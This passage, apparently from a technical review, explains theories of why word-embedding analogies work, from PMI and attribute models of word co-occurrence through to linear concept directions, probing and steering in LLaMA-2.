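Uncompressed vectors can be used to test part of the derivation. A word's full list of PMI values has one number for each context, and step 2 is the claim that the offsets between such lists are equal, which does not depend on dimensions or training. Levy and Goldberg's sparse count vectors are lists of this kind. Using them with 3CosAdd gave correct answers to almost half of the Google questions, fewer than skip-gram did. So the regularity exists in the raw statistics but is weaker there than in the compressed vectors.

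The test is harsh because those count vectors held positive PMI, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose *he* has a PMI of 0.7 with *king* and −0.7 with *queen*. The difference should be 1.4, but with positive PMI it is 0.7. Some of the missing accuracy must come from this clipping.

### Compression and rare words

Real skip-gram vectors have too few dimensions to match PMI exactly. Levy and Goldberg compared three ways to represent the same table on English Wikipedia. One kept the shifted positive PMI values uncompressed. Another compressed them to 1,000 dimensions with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that treats every cell of a table as equally important. The last was skip-gram with 1,000 dimensions. For k = 5, the percentages were:

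| Vectors | Distance from the best value of skip-gram's objective | Google questions correct | Grammatical questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed PMI | 0.00004 | 64.4 | 46.6 |
| SVD | 94.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| Skip-gram | 7.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

The uncompressed vectors fit the theory almost perfectly but do much worse than skip-gram on grammar questions. Levy and Goldberg scored the analogy questions with 3CosMul, and they report that skip-gram's lead on grammar is even larger with vector addition. They suspect this is because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs, and grammar shows mostly in very common neighbouring words such as *the*, *many*, *will* and *had*. If they are right, performance on analogies depends more on which PMI values the vectors get right than on how many.

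In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) measured how far word2vec vectors are from a straightforward compression of PMI. They trained the vectors on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, with settings that should bring them as close to PMI as possible. They computed each word's vector from its PMI values and correlated the result with the trained vector. The average correlation over the 10,000 most frequent words was 0.64, and the correlation for *king* was 0.83.

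In the vectors that Arora and colleagues fitted directly to PMI, the typical dot product was off by 17%. Errors of this size should be enough to ruin the analogies, because an analogy score combines six dot products and the best answer usually beats the runner-up by a small margin. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier explanations fail because their derivation is valid for exact PMI, which is never available in practice. Ri and colleagues partly address this problem. They prove that parallel offsets come largely from the co-occurrence statistics in any model that pulls together words that occur together and pushes the others apart, so the effect doesn't depend on skip-gram's particular formula.

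Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and compared skip-gram's dot products with PMI − log k. The errors were centred on zero and shrank as the pairs became more frequent. Accuracy on the Google questions fits this pattern. It was 95.4% for common countries and their capitals, which occur together a median of 3,436.5 times, and 9.2% for countries and their currencies, which occur together a median of 19 times. The three relations with the rarest pairs also had the three lowest scores. But the relations differ in other ways too. For example, many countries have currencies with the same name.

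### Distances within a pair

The ratio condition involves every word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that involves only the four words of the analogy. Equal offsets form a parallelogram, and opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. The squared length of the side from x to y is x·x + y·y − 2x·y, which contains dot products between word vectors. The PMI equation covers only dot products between a word vector and a context vector, so they add two assumptions:

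- Each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by a positive constant λ, the same for all words.
- Every word has the same probability, ρ, of occurring near itself.

With these, and with exact PMI, the squared distance becomes

λ|x − y|² = 2 log ρ − [PMI(x,y) + log p(x,y)]

They call the quantity in square brackets the co-occurrence-shifted PMI, or csPMI. A relation can have a constant offset only if all its pairs have the same csPMI. The other two sides of each parallelogram must also have equal csPMI. The four word vectors must lie in one plane as well, because in three or more dimensions four points can have equal opposite sides without forming a parallelogram.

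The prediction holds reasonably well. Across the 14 relations of the Google set, accuracy was lower for relations whose pairs varied more in csPMI, with a correlation of −0.70. Relations of a similar kind also had similar average csPMI, from about −9 for capitals to −17.5 for adjectives and their adverbs, with verb forms in between. Across random pairs of words, csPMI correlated with distance in the expected direction at 0.50, which leaves most of the variation in distance unexplained.

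The assumption about context vectors is the least well supported. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram's word vectors lie in a narrow cone that points away from the context vectors, which is close to the opposite of what the theory assumes. Allen and Hospedales add a mathematical objection to treating the two kinds of vector as the same. If they were the same, PMI would be a table of dot products among a single set of vectors, which can't have negative eigenvalues, but the PMI tables of ordinary corpora do have them.

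This theory also conflicts more directly with experiment. It makes the distance between *king* and *queen* depend on how often the two words occur together, so deleting all their co-occurrences should move them infinitely far apart. Korchinski and colleagues deleted from their Wikipedia counts all co-occurrences between the two words of each pair in a relation, and the analogies survived with little loss. Compressed vectors evidently get the offset from each word's co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary, as the ratio condition implies. The csPMI of a pair is then better understood as an effect of a regular relation than as its cause.

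### Paraphrases

Other theories explain addition first and derive analogies from it. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, start from sums such as *man* + *royal* ≈ *king*. They say that a word paraphrases a set of words if other words are as likely to appear near it as near the whole set. In practice no word matches perfectly, so they take the closest.

Their result concerns skip-gram in its basic form, where p(x|man) is proportional to exp(*man*·c(x)). The model treats neighbouring words as independent of one another, and from this it follows that

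p(x|man, royal) ∝ p(x|man) · p(x|royal) / p(x) ∝ exp((*man* + *royal*)·c(x)) / p(x)

If all words were equally frequent, p(x) would be constant, and what remains would be exactly the distribution of a word whose vector is *man* + *royal*. Analogies then follow by subtraction. If *king* is *queen* plus some vector r, which need not correspond to any word, and *man* is *woman* plus the same r, then *king* − *queen* = *man* − *woman*.

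Word frequencies vary widely, and Gittens and colleagues call the assumption of equal frequency unrealistic. With real frequencies, the 1/p(x) stays in the formula, and the vector that paraphrases a set of words is the solution of a system of non-linear equations instead of the sum of their vectors. As partial support, Gittens and colleagues cite Mikolov and colleagues' finding that evening out word frequencies before training makes addition work better.

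Allen and Hospedales get round this by using vectors that factorise PMI, since PMI already contains the division by p(x). They also drop the assumption that the words are independent and keep track of what it costs. For the standard analogy, they show that

PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + errors

where PMI(queen) is the whole list of PMI values for *queen*. The errors are of two kinds. The paraphrase error compares the words that occur near *king* and *woman* together with those that occur near *queen* and *man* together. The dependence errors measure how strongly the two words in each of these sets attract or avoid each other. Compressing the lists into vectors roughly preserves the equation, and log k cancels because there are two words on each side.

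This equation is true for any four words, even unrelated ones such as *boat*, *senate*, *yellow* and *Tuesday*, because the errors are defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. It explains analogies only if the errors are small for true analogies and large otherwise. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with a plot in which the total error is smallest for *queen*. But the total error is the gap between *queen* and *king* − *man* + *woman*, so the plot shows again that *queen* is the nearest word to that sum.

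Fournier and Dunbar tested the explanation by counting triples of words in text8 and computing the errors for the BATS analogies. Only 16% of the word sets that the theory requires, such as *king* together with *woman*, occurred within a five-word window. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window still solved the analogies about as well as usual.

For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely their neighbouring words matched those of, for example, *king* and *woman*. If paraphrase explained the analogy, *queen* and *man* should rank near the top. For the 13 grammatical relations they could score, the right pair had a median rank between 1.5 million and 6.8 million.

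One objection to Fournier and Dunbar's test is that text8 is small and most counts of triples are zero, so they had to replace the zeros with arbitrary values. Allen and Hospedales anticipated zero counts and assume a corpus and window large enough for every count to be positive. That assumption keeps the algebra valid but doesn't save the explanation, because the vectors were also trained on text8, so whatever made their offsets regular must have been present there. A rank of 1.5 million out of 100 million is well above chance, so analogies and paraphrases are related, but the match is too weak to explain how the vectors can be used to pick out one word from thousands.

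### A random walk through topics

Unlike these later theories, the older theory of Arora and colleagues explains why compressed vectors do better than the PMI values they compress. It models text as generated one word at a time. At each step, a hidden topic vector t lies on a sphere, and the next word is w with probability proportional to exp(t·w). The topic vector then moves slightly in a random direction, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic.

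Arora and colleagues assume that word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point in all directions about equally. The probabilities at each moment have to add up to 1, so the model divides exp(t·w) by its sum over the whole vocabulary. With isotropic vectors, that sum, Z, is nearly the same for every topic. Averaging over all topics then gives, for d dimensions,

log p(w,w′) ≈ |w + w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z
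log p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w,w′) gives PMI(w,w′) ≈ w·w′/d. This is the PMI equation again, but for low-dimensional vectors, which Levy and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover.

For a pair such as *king* and *queen*, each word x in the vocabulary gives one equation, in which x·(*king* − *queen*)/d equals the logarithm of the ratio for x, plus an error. With the n = 68,430 words that Arora and colleagues used and d = 300 dimensions, there are 68,430 equations for 300 unknown numbers. Fitting them all at once averages out the errors. This multiplies the relative error by about √(d/n), which is 0.07 here. An uncompressed PMI vector has as many dimensions as there are equations, so the errors don't average out.

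The argument requires the errors to be unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors. That seems doubtful for errors like the one that *bee* causes, because *hive*, *honey* and *worker* would all be off in the same way, so their errors wouldn't cancel.

Arora and colleagues tested several of the model's predictions on vectors they trained on Wikipedia. Z was mostly within 10% of its average across 1,000 random topic directions. For each relation, they also found the direction that best fits all the offsets. The offsets had an average cosine of 0.51 with this direction and 0.035 with the next-best one. They conclude that each relation has a single direction and that the rest is noise. There is a lot of noise, since a cosine of 0.51 means that the shared direction accounts for about a quarter of an offset's squared length. Two such offsets with nothing else in common would have a cosine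 of 0.26 with each other, close to the 0.3 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflection. For countries and capitals, part of the shared direction will reflect only the gap between the two clusters.

The model also predicts that frequent words have longer vectors. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, squared length correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of frequency, but the correlation was much weaker for word2vec and GloVe. The csPMI theory implies that rare words have longer vectors, so the two theories can't both be right about skip-gram.

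Isotropy has drawn the most criticism. Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram vectors lie in a narrow cone, so they are not isotropic. Korchinski and colleagues base their objection on the eigenvalues of the PMI table, each of which gives the strength of one pattern in the table. If the word vectors spread evenly over d directions, the table would have d equal eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, the eigenvalues vary widely, with no group of nearly identical ones.

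Arora and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. They report singular values, whose squares are the eigenvalues, and in their vectors the average eigenvalue is about ten times the smallest. But the errors can average out without equal eigenvalues, as long as the smallest isn't tiny compared with the average, and a factor of ten only makes the averaging less efficient. The figures for other models are harder to reconcile with the theory. The factor was about 2 for GloVe, 10 for skip-gram and 100 for CBOW. If isotropy were what makes analogies work, CBOW should have done worst of the three, but it got the most Google questions right, at 74%.

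Korchinski and colleagues consider another objection more basic. The random-walk model sets the shape of the space of meanings without reference to relations such as male and female, and it adds the ratio condition as a separate assumption. If all directions are equally strong, there is also no reason for the strongest patterns in the table to be related to analogies, as they are in real text. They instead describe each word by a list of attributes, such as royal or feminine, and derive the ratio condition from this description.

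## Deriving offsets from word attributes

Korchinski and colleagues start from psychology experiments in which people describe things by listing their features. They assume that a word's features determine which other words it occurs near. In their model, every word has d attributes, each either +1 or −1. With the attributes royal and female, *king* is (+1, −1) and *woman* is (−1, +1). The words sit at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, much like Rumelhart and Abrahamson's kinship terms, but here the words' positions determine how often they occur together.

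Attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common. Sharing a value then multiplies the co-occurrence ratio of two words by 1 + s_k, and having opposite values multiplies it by 1 − s_k. The attributes act independently, so all the factors multiply:

M(i,j) = (1 + s₁·α₁(i)·α₁(j)) × … × (1 + s_d·α_d(i)·α_d(j))

where α_k(i) is the value of attribute k for word i. Suppose royal has strength 0.6 and female 0.2. *King* and *queen* agree on royal and differ on female, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The full table is:

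| M | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

The diagonal is unrealistic, since words rarely occur next to themselves, but it is only one entry per row. Each quarter of the table is the small table for female (1.2 and 0.8 in the first row, 0.8 and 1.2 in the second) multiplied by 1.6 or 0.4. A table with this structure is a Kronecker product. Its eigenvectors are products of the small tables' eigenvectors, so one can work them out by hand.

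The ratio condition, which earlier theories had to assume, follows from the model. In each row, the *man* entry divided by the *woman* entry equals the *king* entry divided by the *queen* entry. These ratios are 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67 from top to bottom. The royal attribute contributes the same factor to both words of a pair, so it cancels.

### From logarithms to vectors

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. For an attribute of strength s, the term is ½ ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)) times the product of the two words' values for that attribute, plus a constant.

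1. For royal, the coefficient is ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.693. For female, it is ½ ln(1.2/0.8) = 0.203.
2. The constants add up to −0.244. So log M(i,j) is 0.693 times the product of the two royal values, plus 0.203 times the product of the two female values, minus 0.244.
3. Multiply each word's royal value by √0.693 = 0.833 and its female value by √0.203 = 0.450. *King* becomes (0.833, −0.450), *man* (−0.833, −0.450) and *woman* (−0.833, 0.450). The dot products of these vectors equal log M apart from the constant.
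4. King − man + woman is (0.833 + 0.833 − 0.833, −0.450 + 0.450 + 0.450) = (0.833, 0.450), which is exactly the vector for *queen*.

No extra coordinate can reproduce the constant, because the constant is negative and a vector's dot product with itself can't be. But the constant is the same for every word, so it would cancel in any offset.

The vectors are affine in the attributes, meaning that each coordinate is a weighted sum of the word's attribute values plus a constant. Changing *female* from −1 to +1 therefore always adds the same vector, here (0, 0.90), whatever the word's other attributes are. These equal offsets satisfy the strongest of the four readings of the analogy equation. With d attributes, log M has d eigenvectors that carry attributes, and word vectors that keep all d satisfy every analogy exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are. With fewer dimensions, the weakest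 attributes are lost first. In one dimension, *king* and *queen* are both 0.833, so they can't be distinguished.

Real attributes are rarely balanced. For example, few words are royal. Korchinski and colleagues allow for this with a second parameter per attribute, which adds terms to log M that each depend on the attributes of only one word, so the vectors stay affine in the attributes. They also add a third value, 0, for words such as *boat* that are neither male nor female. This adds a direction that separates gendered from neutral words. *Man* and *woman* have the same position along it, so it doesn't affect the offset between them.

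### Why the raw ratios fail

Without the logarithm, the attributes stay multiplied together. In the example, M has four eigenvectors. One has the same value for every word, one separates royal from common words, and one separates female from male words. The fourth is proportional to the product of the two attributes, so it is positive for *queen* and *man* and negative for *king* and *woman*. The eigenvalues are 4, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

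The product direction breaks the analogy because the product falls from *man* to *woman* but rises from *king* to *queen*. With all four dimensions, king − man + woman has a product coordinate of −1.04, while *queen* has 0.35. The result is closer to *king* (distance 1.13) than to *queen* (1.39).

With three dimensions, the vectors leave out the product, and the analogy is exact again. This works only because the product of the strengths, 0.12, is smaller than the weaker strength, 0.2. If a vocabulary has three attributes with strengths 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the product of the first two is 0.30, which is larger than the weakest strength. Vectors with enough dimensions to include all three attributes then also include a product. Vectors made from M therefore give good analogies only if the strengths are small and similar and the vectors have at most d + 1 dimensions.

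In simulations with eight attributes of almost equal strength, vectors from M reached 100% accuracy on analogies at 9 dimensions. When Korchinski and colleagues drew the strengths at random between 0 and 1, vectors from M usually did not reach 100% at any dimension. Vectors from log M reached it at 8 dimensions in both cases.

### Wikipedia, and the order of learning

Korchinski and colleagues tested the model on Wikipedia by counting co-occurrences for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and compressing both M and log M to various numbers of dimensions. On the Google set of 19,544 questions, accuracy with log M rose with the number of dimensions, then levelled off, and was always higher than with M. This fits the model, but theories based on PMI would also predict the advantage of the logarithm. The test compares the shapes of curves and doesn't identify which attributes Wikipedia's words have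 or how strong they are.

The advantage of the logarithm also depends on a detail. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm, so pairs that never occur together got −4.6 instead of minus infinity. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, show how much the treatment of such pairs matters. They trained or computed 200-dimensional vectors from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, also with a 10,000-word vocabulary, and scored them on the Google questions:

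| Vectors | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1 |
| Top eigenvectors of the normalised matrix M\* | 66.3 |
| Compressed positive PMI | 50.6 |
| Compressed plain PMI | 8.4 |

Plain PMI fails because compression mostly fits the large negative values of word pairs that rarely co-occur. The normalised matrix M\* has entries 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), which never go below −2. It also removes most of the product problem. In the four-word example, its eigenvalues are 2.61 for royal, 0.71 for female and 0.06 for their product.

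All these scores concern common words. By Karkada and colleagues' count, a vocabulary of 10,000 keeps only 53% of the analogy pairs.

Their simplified word2vec replaces the training loss with the first few terms of its Taylor series, a good approximation while the dot products are small, and weights the word pairs so that very frequent ones don't dominate. Training then amounts to fitting the dot products to M\*, and Karkada and colleagues could solve it exactly. If the vectors start out very small, they grow along one eigenvector of M\* at a time, largest eigenvalue first. Growth along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes off at a time of about

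(1/λ) · ln(λ/ε)

where ε is the squared size that the vectors start with in that direction. With ε = 0.0001, royal appears at time 3.9 in the four-word example, female at 12.5, and their product not until about 111. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) contains a similar result for networks that learn facts about living things. They learn the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish, because it explains more of the training data.

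Karkada and colleagues' solution lets one compute embeddings from the counts without training. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computes all its word embeddings this way.

In Wikipedia, the first directions correspond to broad topics rather than to attributes like royal or female. The words nearest to the first direction are people's names such as *scott* and *frank*, and those nearest to the next two concern government and geography. Karkada and colleagues could no longer see a theme by the hundredth direction. A relation's offset usually spreads over a handful of strong directions. For verb pairs such as *went* and *going*, many of these concern history or change over time.

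This doesn't refute the attribute model, which requires constant offsets but not a separate eigenvector for each attribute. Rotating all the vectors together mixes the attributes across the coordinates but keeps the analogies exact. The mixing does make the attributes harder to find and the match between model and text less direct.

Adding dimensions brings in noise as well as signal. To separate the two, Karkada and colleagues examined how the offsets of about 30 word pairs per relation vary. They found one strong pattern, mostly the average offset, and the rest looked like random noise. As the number of dimensions grew, the ratio of this pattern's strength to the noise first rose and then fell. Relations with a higher peak ratio had higher analogy scores.

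Accuracy often stayed high after the relative strength had fallen. Words lie further apart in more dimensions, so fewer of them are near the target. For France : Paris :: Japan : ?, *Tokyo* can remain the nearest word while its distance from the target grows. So accuracy that levels off as dimension increases, as in the Wikipedia test, doesn't mean the offsets remain equally regular.

### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

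No real table of counts follows the model exactly, so Korchinski and colleagues multiplied each entry by a random factor. With log M, accuracy remained excellent even when the noise in the logarithms had a standard deviation of about 1, because random errors share no consistent pattern. In a table of N words, noise of size σ has a largest eigenvalue of about 2σ√N, whereas an attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. Eight attributes give 256 words, so noise of size 1 has a largest eigenvalue of about 32, while an attribute of strength 0.2 has an eigenvalue of 256 × 0.203 = 52. Noise also raises the eigenvalue of a real pattern, so an attribute is lost only if its own eigenvalue is below about σ√N, which is 16 here. An attribute of strength 0.05, with an eigenvalue of 13, would be lost here but would stand out in a larger vocabulary.

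Noise does the most harm when the vectors have more dimensions than the d attributes, because the extra dimensions hold only noise. The analogies break down when the number of dimensions reaches the order of √N/σ, or about 16 in this example.

Like the random-walk theory, the proof requires the errors to be independent, which is doubtful for errors such as the excess of *bee* near *queen*.

The model also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is false. To test how much this matters, Korchinski and colleagues took twelve attributes, which make 4,096 possible words, and kept a random 15% of them. This deleted more than 97% of the table's entries. Even with some noise added, analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions. In the model without noise, missing words don't distort the offsets, because each remaining entry of log M is still the same sum over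 attributes. Missing words do make the offsets more sensitive to noise, since fewer words are left to average it out.

When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the direct pairs of a relation from their counts, they were repeating an experiment that Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, had first done on text. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of one of its pairs, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, and trained new word2vec vectors on what was left. A stricter version deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole word list. They used the CBOW variant and scored it with 3CosAdd, barring the question words. The percentages of correct answers for vectors trained on Wikipedia were:

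| Relation in the Google set | All sentences | Pairs deleted | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, common countries | 61.9 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Capitals, all countries | 66.8 | 48.1 | 51.4 |
| Currencies | 31.4 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
| Cities and states | 19.7 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Male–female pairs | 78.1 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Nationality adjectives | 95.9 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Average | 59.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 |

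Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for nationality adjectives but understates the loss for capitals. In a second corpus, of web pages, the average fell from 51.9% to 43.7%, and to 41.2% under the stricter rule. The score for male–female pairs fell from 91.1% to 69.8% under the stricter rule. Part of that drop could come from removing 2.8 million sentences about men, women and families, but adding other sentences with the same words raised the score only to 72.9%.

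The attribute model explains why most of the structure survives when the pairs are deleted. Each word has one partner in the relation, so the deletion changes a single entry in each row of the table. The eigenvalues of this change are at most of order √N, again small compared with N.

For Australia : Canberra :: Spain : ?, *Madrid* fell to fifth place after the sentences were removed, and the top two answers were *Barcelona* and *Valencia*. The vectors still encoded which cities are large and Spanish, but had lost some of what distinguishes the capital. 3CosAdd also rewards closeness within a pair, so the score can't show whether the offsets became less regular or *Madrid* moved away from *Spain*.

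### Ambiguous words

Korchinski and colleagues give *bank* as an example of a kind of word that their model leaves out. Its ratio with any context word is the average of the ratios for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Suppose its money and river senses are equally common, and the relevant attributes are financial and outdoor, each with strength 0.6. The money sense is (+1, −1) and the river sense is (−1, +1).

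| Context word | Ratio with the money sense | Ratio with the river sense | Ratio with *bank* | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan (financial, indoor) | 2.56 | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| water (not financial, outdoor) | 0.16 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| a word that is both financial and outdoor | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| a word that is neither | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.45 |

For a word with one sense, the logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute, so the first two rows must have the same total as the last two. For *bank*, the totals are 0.61 and −0.89. Averaging the senses brings back the product of attributes that the logarithm had removed, and no vector that is affine in the attributes can fit that product.

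However, a single ambiguous word changes only one row and one column of the table, which barely affects the vectors of other words. Some analogies with *bank* itself still work too. If *bank* and *banks* have the same mixture of senses, the plural multiplies both senses by the same factor. That factor can be taken out of the average, so the offset from *bank* to *banks* is the ordinary plural offset. The offset changes when only one word of a pair has the extra sense, as with *queen*, which can also mean a bee. This may partly explain why inflection has the most consistent offsets in word2vec, since two forms of a word tend to share their senses.

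Real embeddings may also heavily favour one sense of a word. *ICA Lens* examines the vector that GPT-2 assigns to *bank* before processing the context. The vector's strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "A Room or Place", and none relates to rivers.

### Circles and trees

Two papers from 2026 extend the model to non-binary attributes but don't address ambiguous words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* covers continuous attributes such as the time of year, and leaves *May* out of one of its main tests because the word is ambiguous. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* excludes ambiguous words from the start. Both papers share authors with Korchinski and colleagues' work, so they aren't independent checks of the theory.

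In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The *Symmetry* paper proves that this places the months on a circle in the two strongest dimensions. The step from one month to the next therefore changes direction around the year. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, and only neighbouring steps are nearly parallel. Although the months are arranged very regularly, adding the same offset to each month's vector does not give the following month.

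The months still formed a circle in the right order after all co-occurrences between them were removed, in a test with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions. Seasonal words such as *ski*, *beach* and *hurricane* supply the missing information, just as the rest of the vocabulary does for gender. A model that combines binary attributes with seasons also produces the circle.

Nested categories cause a different problem. The difference between birds and fish applies only to animals, so *oak* has no sensible value for it. The *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* paper replaces the list of attributes with distance in WordNet's tree of categories, in which *bird* is one step from *animal* and two steps from *fish*. Words closer in the tree occur together more often, and M\* falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The paper proves that the strongest directions then separate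 broad categories before narrow ones, for example plants from animals before birds from fish. For many sampled 15-word trees, the strongest directions in word2vec-style vectors matched this prediction much better than when the words were shuffled.

The theory also implies that the relation between a category and its members has almost no constant offset. For a tree of organisms, the paper fits M\* as 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · distance). With enough dimensions to reproduce these values, the offset from *animal* to *bird* and the offset from *plant* to *tree* have a cosine of only 0.03. Each step down the tree adds a nearly new direction. This is consistent with the near-zero offset concentration of lexicographic relations in word2vec, though those relations also include synonyms and opposites.

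## From word offsets to concept directions in language models

Word2vec stores one vector for *bank* and uses it in every sentence. A language model also starts from one stored vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), but each layer then adds a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Researchers call the resulting vectors activations. The activation at *bank* in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. The activations at *king* and *queen* also vary with context, so there is no single offset between them.

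The linear representation hypothesis is a later, modified form of the idea of a constant offset. Elhage and others popularised it in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be almost any property of a text, such as being in French or about a woman. Lee and colleagues found that 5 papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

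A direction for "female" in a language model has to work in any text, while a word offset only relates two stored vectors. The direction should let a researcher read the feature from an activation with a linear classifier (a probe), or change the model's output by adding the direction to the activation (steering). Regular offsets between stored vectors don't guarantee that either method will work.

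### Strong, weak and causal versions

In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature that a network uses is a direction. Several counterexamples refute this. In the weak version, some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that this cannot be refuted, because any feature that fails the test may not be one of those that are directions. The causal version concerns pairs that differ in only one concept, such as *king* and *queen*. It holds that the offsets of all pairs for the same concept share a direction, that a probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

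Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it names a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They show why the feature matters with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was white or black reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99%. The poor result for color was therefore not a good reason to conclude that the model represents the board non-linearly.

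A successful probe shows that the information is in a language model's activations, but later layers may ignore it. To test whether the model uses the information, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

### From pairs of words to a steering vector

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the causal version for the last step of a language model, where it predicts the next token. The model maps the prompt x to a vector h(x) and has one output vector u(y) for every token y. The probability of y is exp(h(x)·u(y)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. This is skip-gram's basic formula with the whole prompt in place of the centre word. The output vectors are fixed, as in word2vec, and only h(x) depends on the context.

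1. Divide the probability of *queen* by that of *king*. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is h(x)·(u(queen) − u(king)).
2. Suppose the offsets of all male–female pairs are parallel to one direction g. Then h(x)·g gives this logarithm for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. So g works as a probe.
3. Add a vector v to h(x). The logarithm changes by v·(u(queen) − u(king)), so a v that has a positive dot product with g makes female words more likely relative to their male counterparts.
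4. To leave the language of the text alone, v must also be perpendicular to the English–French offsets, such as u(roi) − u(king).

The vector to add can therefore differ from the offset. Suppose the female offset is (1, 0) and the French offset is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to h(x) raises both logarithms by 1, which pushes the text towards French as well as female words. Adding (1, −1) raises the female logarithm by 1 and leaves the French one unchanged.

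Training does not fix the angle between those two offsets. Multiplying all output vectors by an invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse change to h(x) leaves every probability the same but can change the cosines between output vectors. In the example, one such change turns the two offsets into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

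Park and colleagues pick a geometry by requiring that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. Gender and language qualify, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, since a word can't make both changes at once. Their causal inner product replaces the dot product of two output-space directions a and b with

a·C⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The vector to add to h(x) is then C⁻¹g. The formula assumes that if one draws a token at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French says almost nothing about whether it is male. Other formulas would satisfy the same requirement, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them.

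### What they found in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Most came from BATS, and the rest included four pairs of languages. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and measured how far the pair's offset pointed along it. The offsets agreed with the direction much better than those of random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*. The concepts that worked included gender, plurals, translation, verb forms, and countries and capitals.

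Random pairs are a weaker baseline than the shuffled pairs used to measure pairing consistency, because country–capital pairs would score higher than random pairs even if countries and capitals only formed two clusters. Some samples were also small, with only 11 male–female pairs and 15 country–capital pairs left after excluding words that the model splits into multiple tokens, such as *princess*.

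The evidence that the directions carry over from stored vectors to whole texts is better. The French–Spanish direction, computed from pairs of words, separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, and the male–female direction did not. Steering worked too. Adding the vector for male-to-female at increasing strength changed the most likely next word as follows:

| Strength | After "Long live the" | After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
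|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | king |
| 0.1 | Queen | king |
| 0.2 | queen | her |
| 0.3 | queen | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | woman |

In the second prompt, the vector made the text female without making *queen* the top word.

The method covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness, for example, has no matching pairs of tokens. A pair can also fit several concepts. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* notes that *king* and *queen* also differ in their first letter and as neighbouring playing cards. The theory applies to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a difference that has no settled explanation.

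### Perpendicular by default

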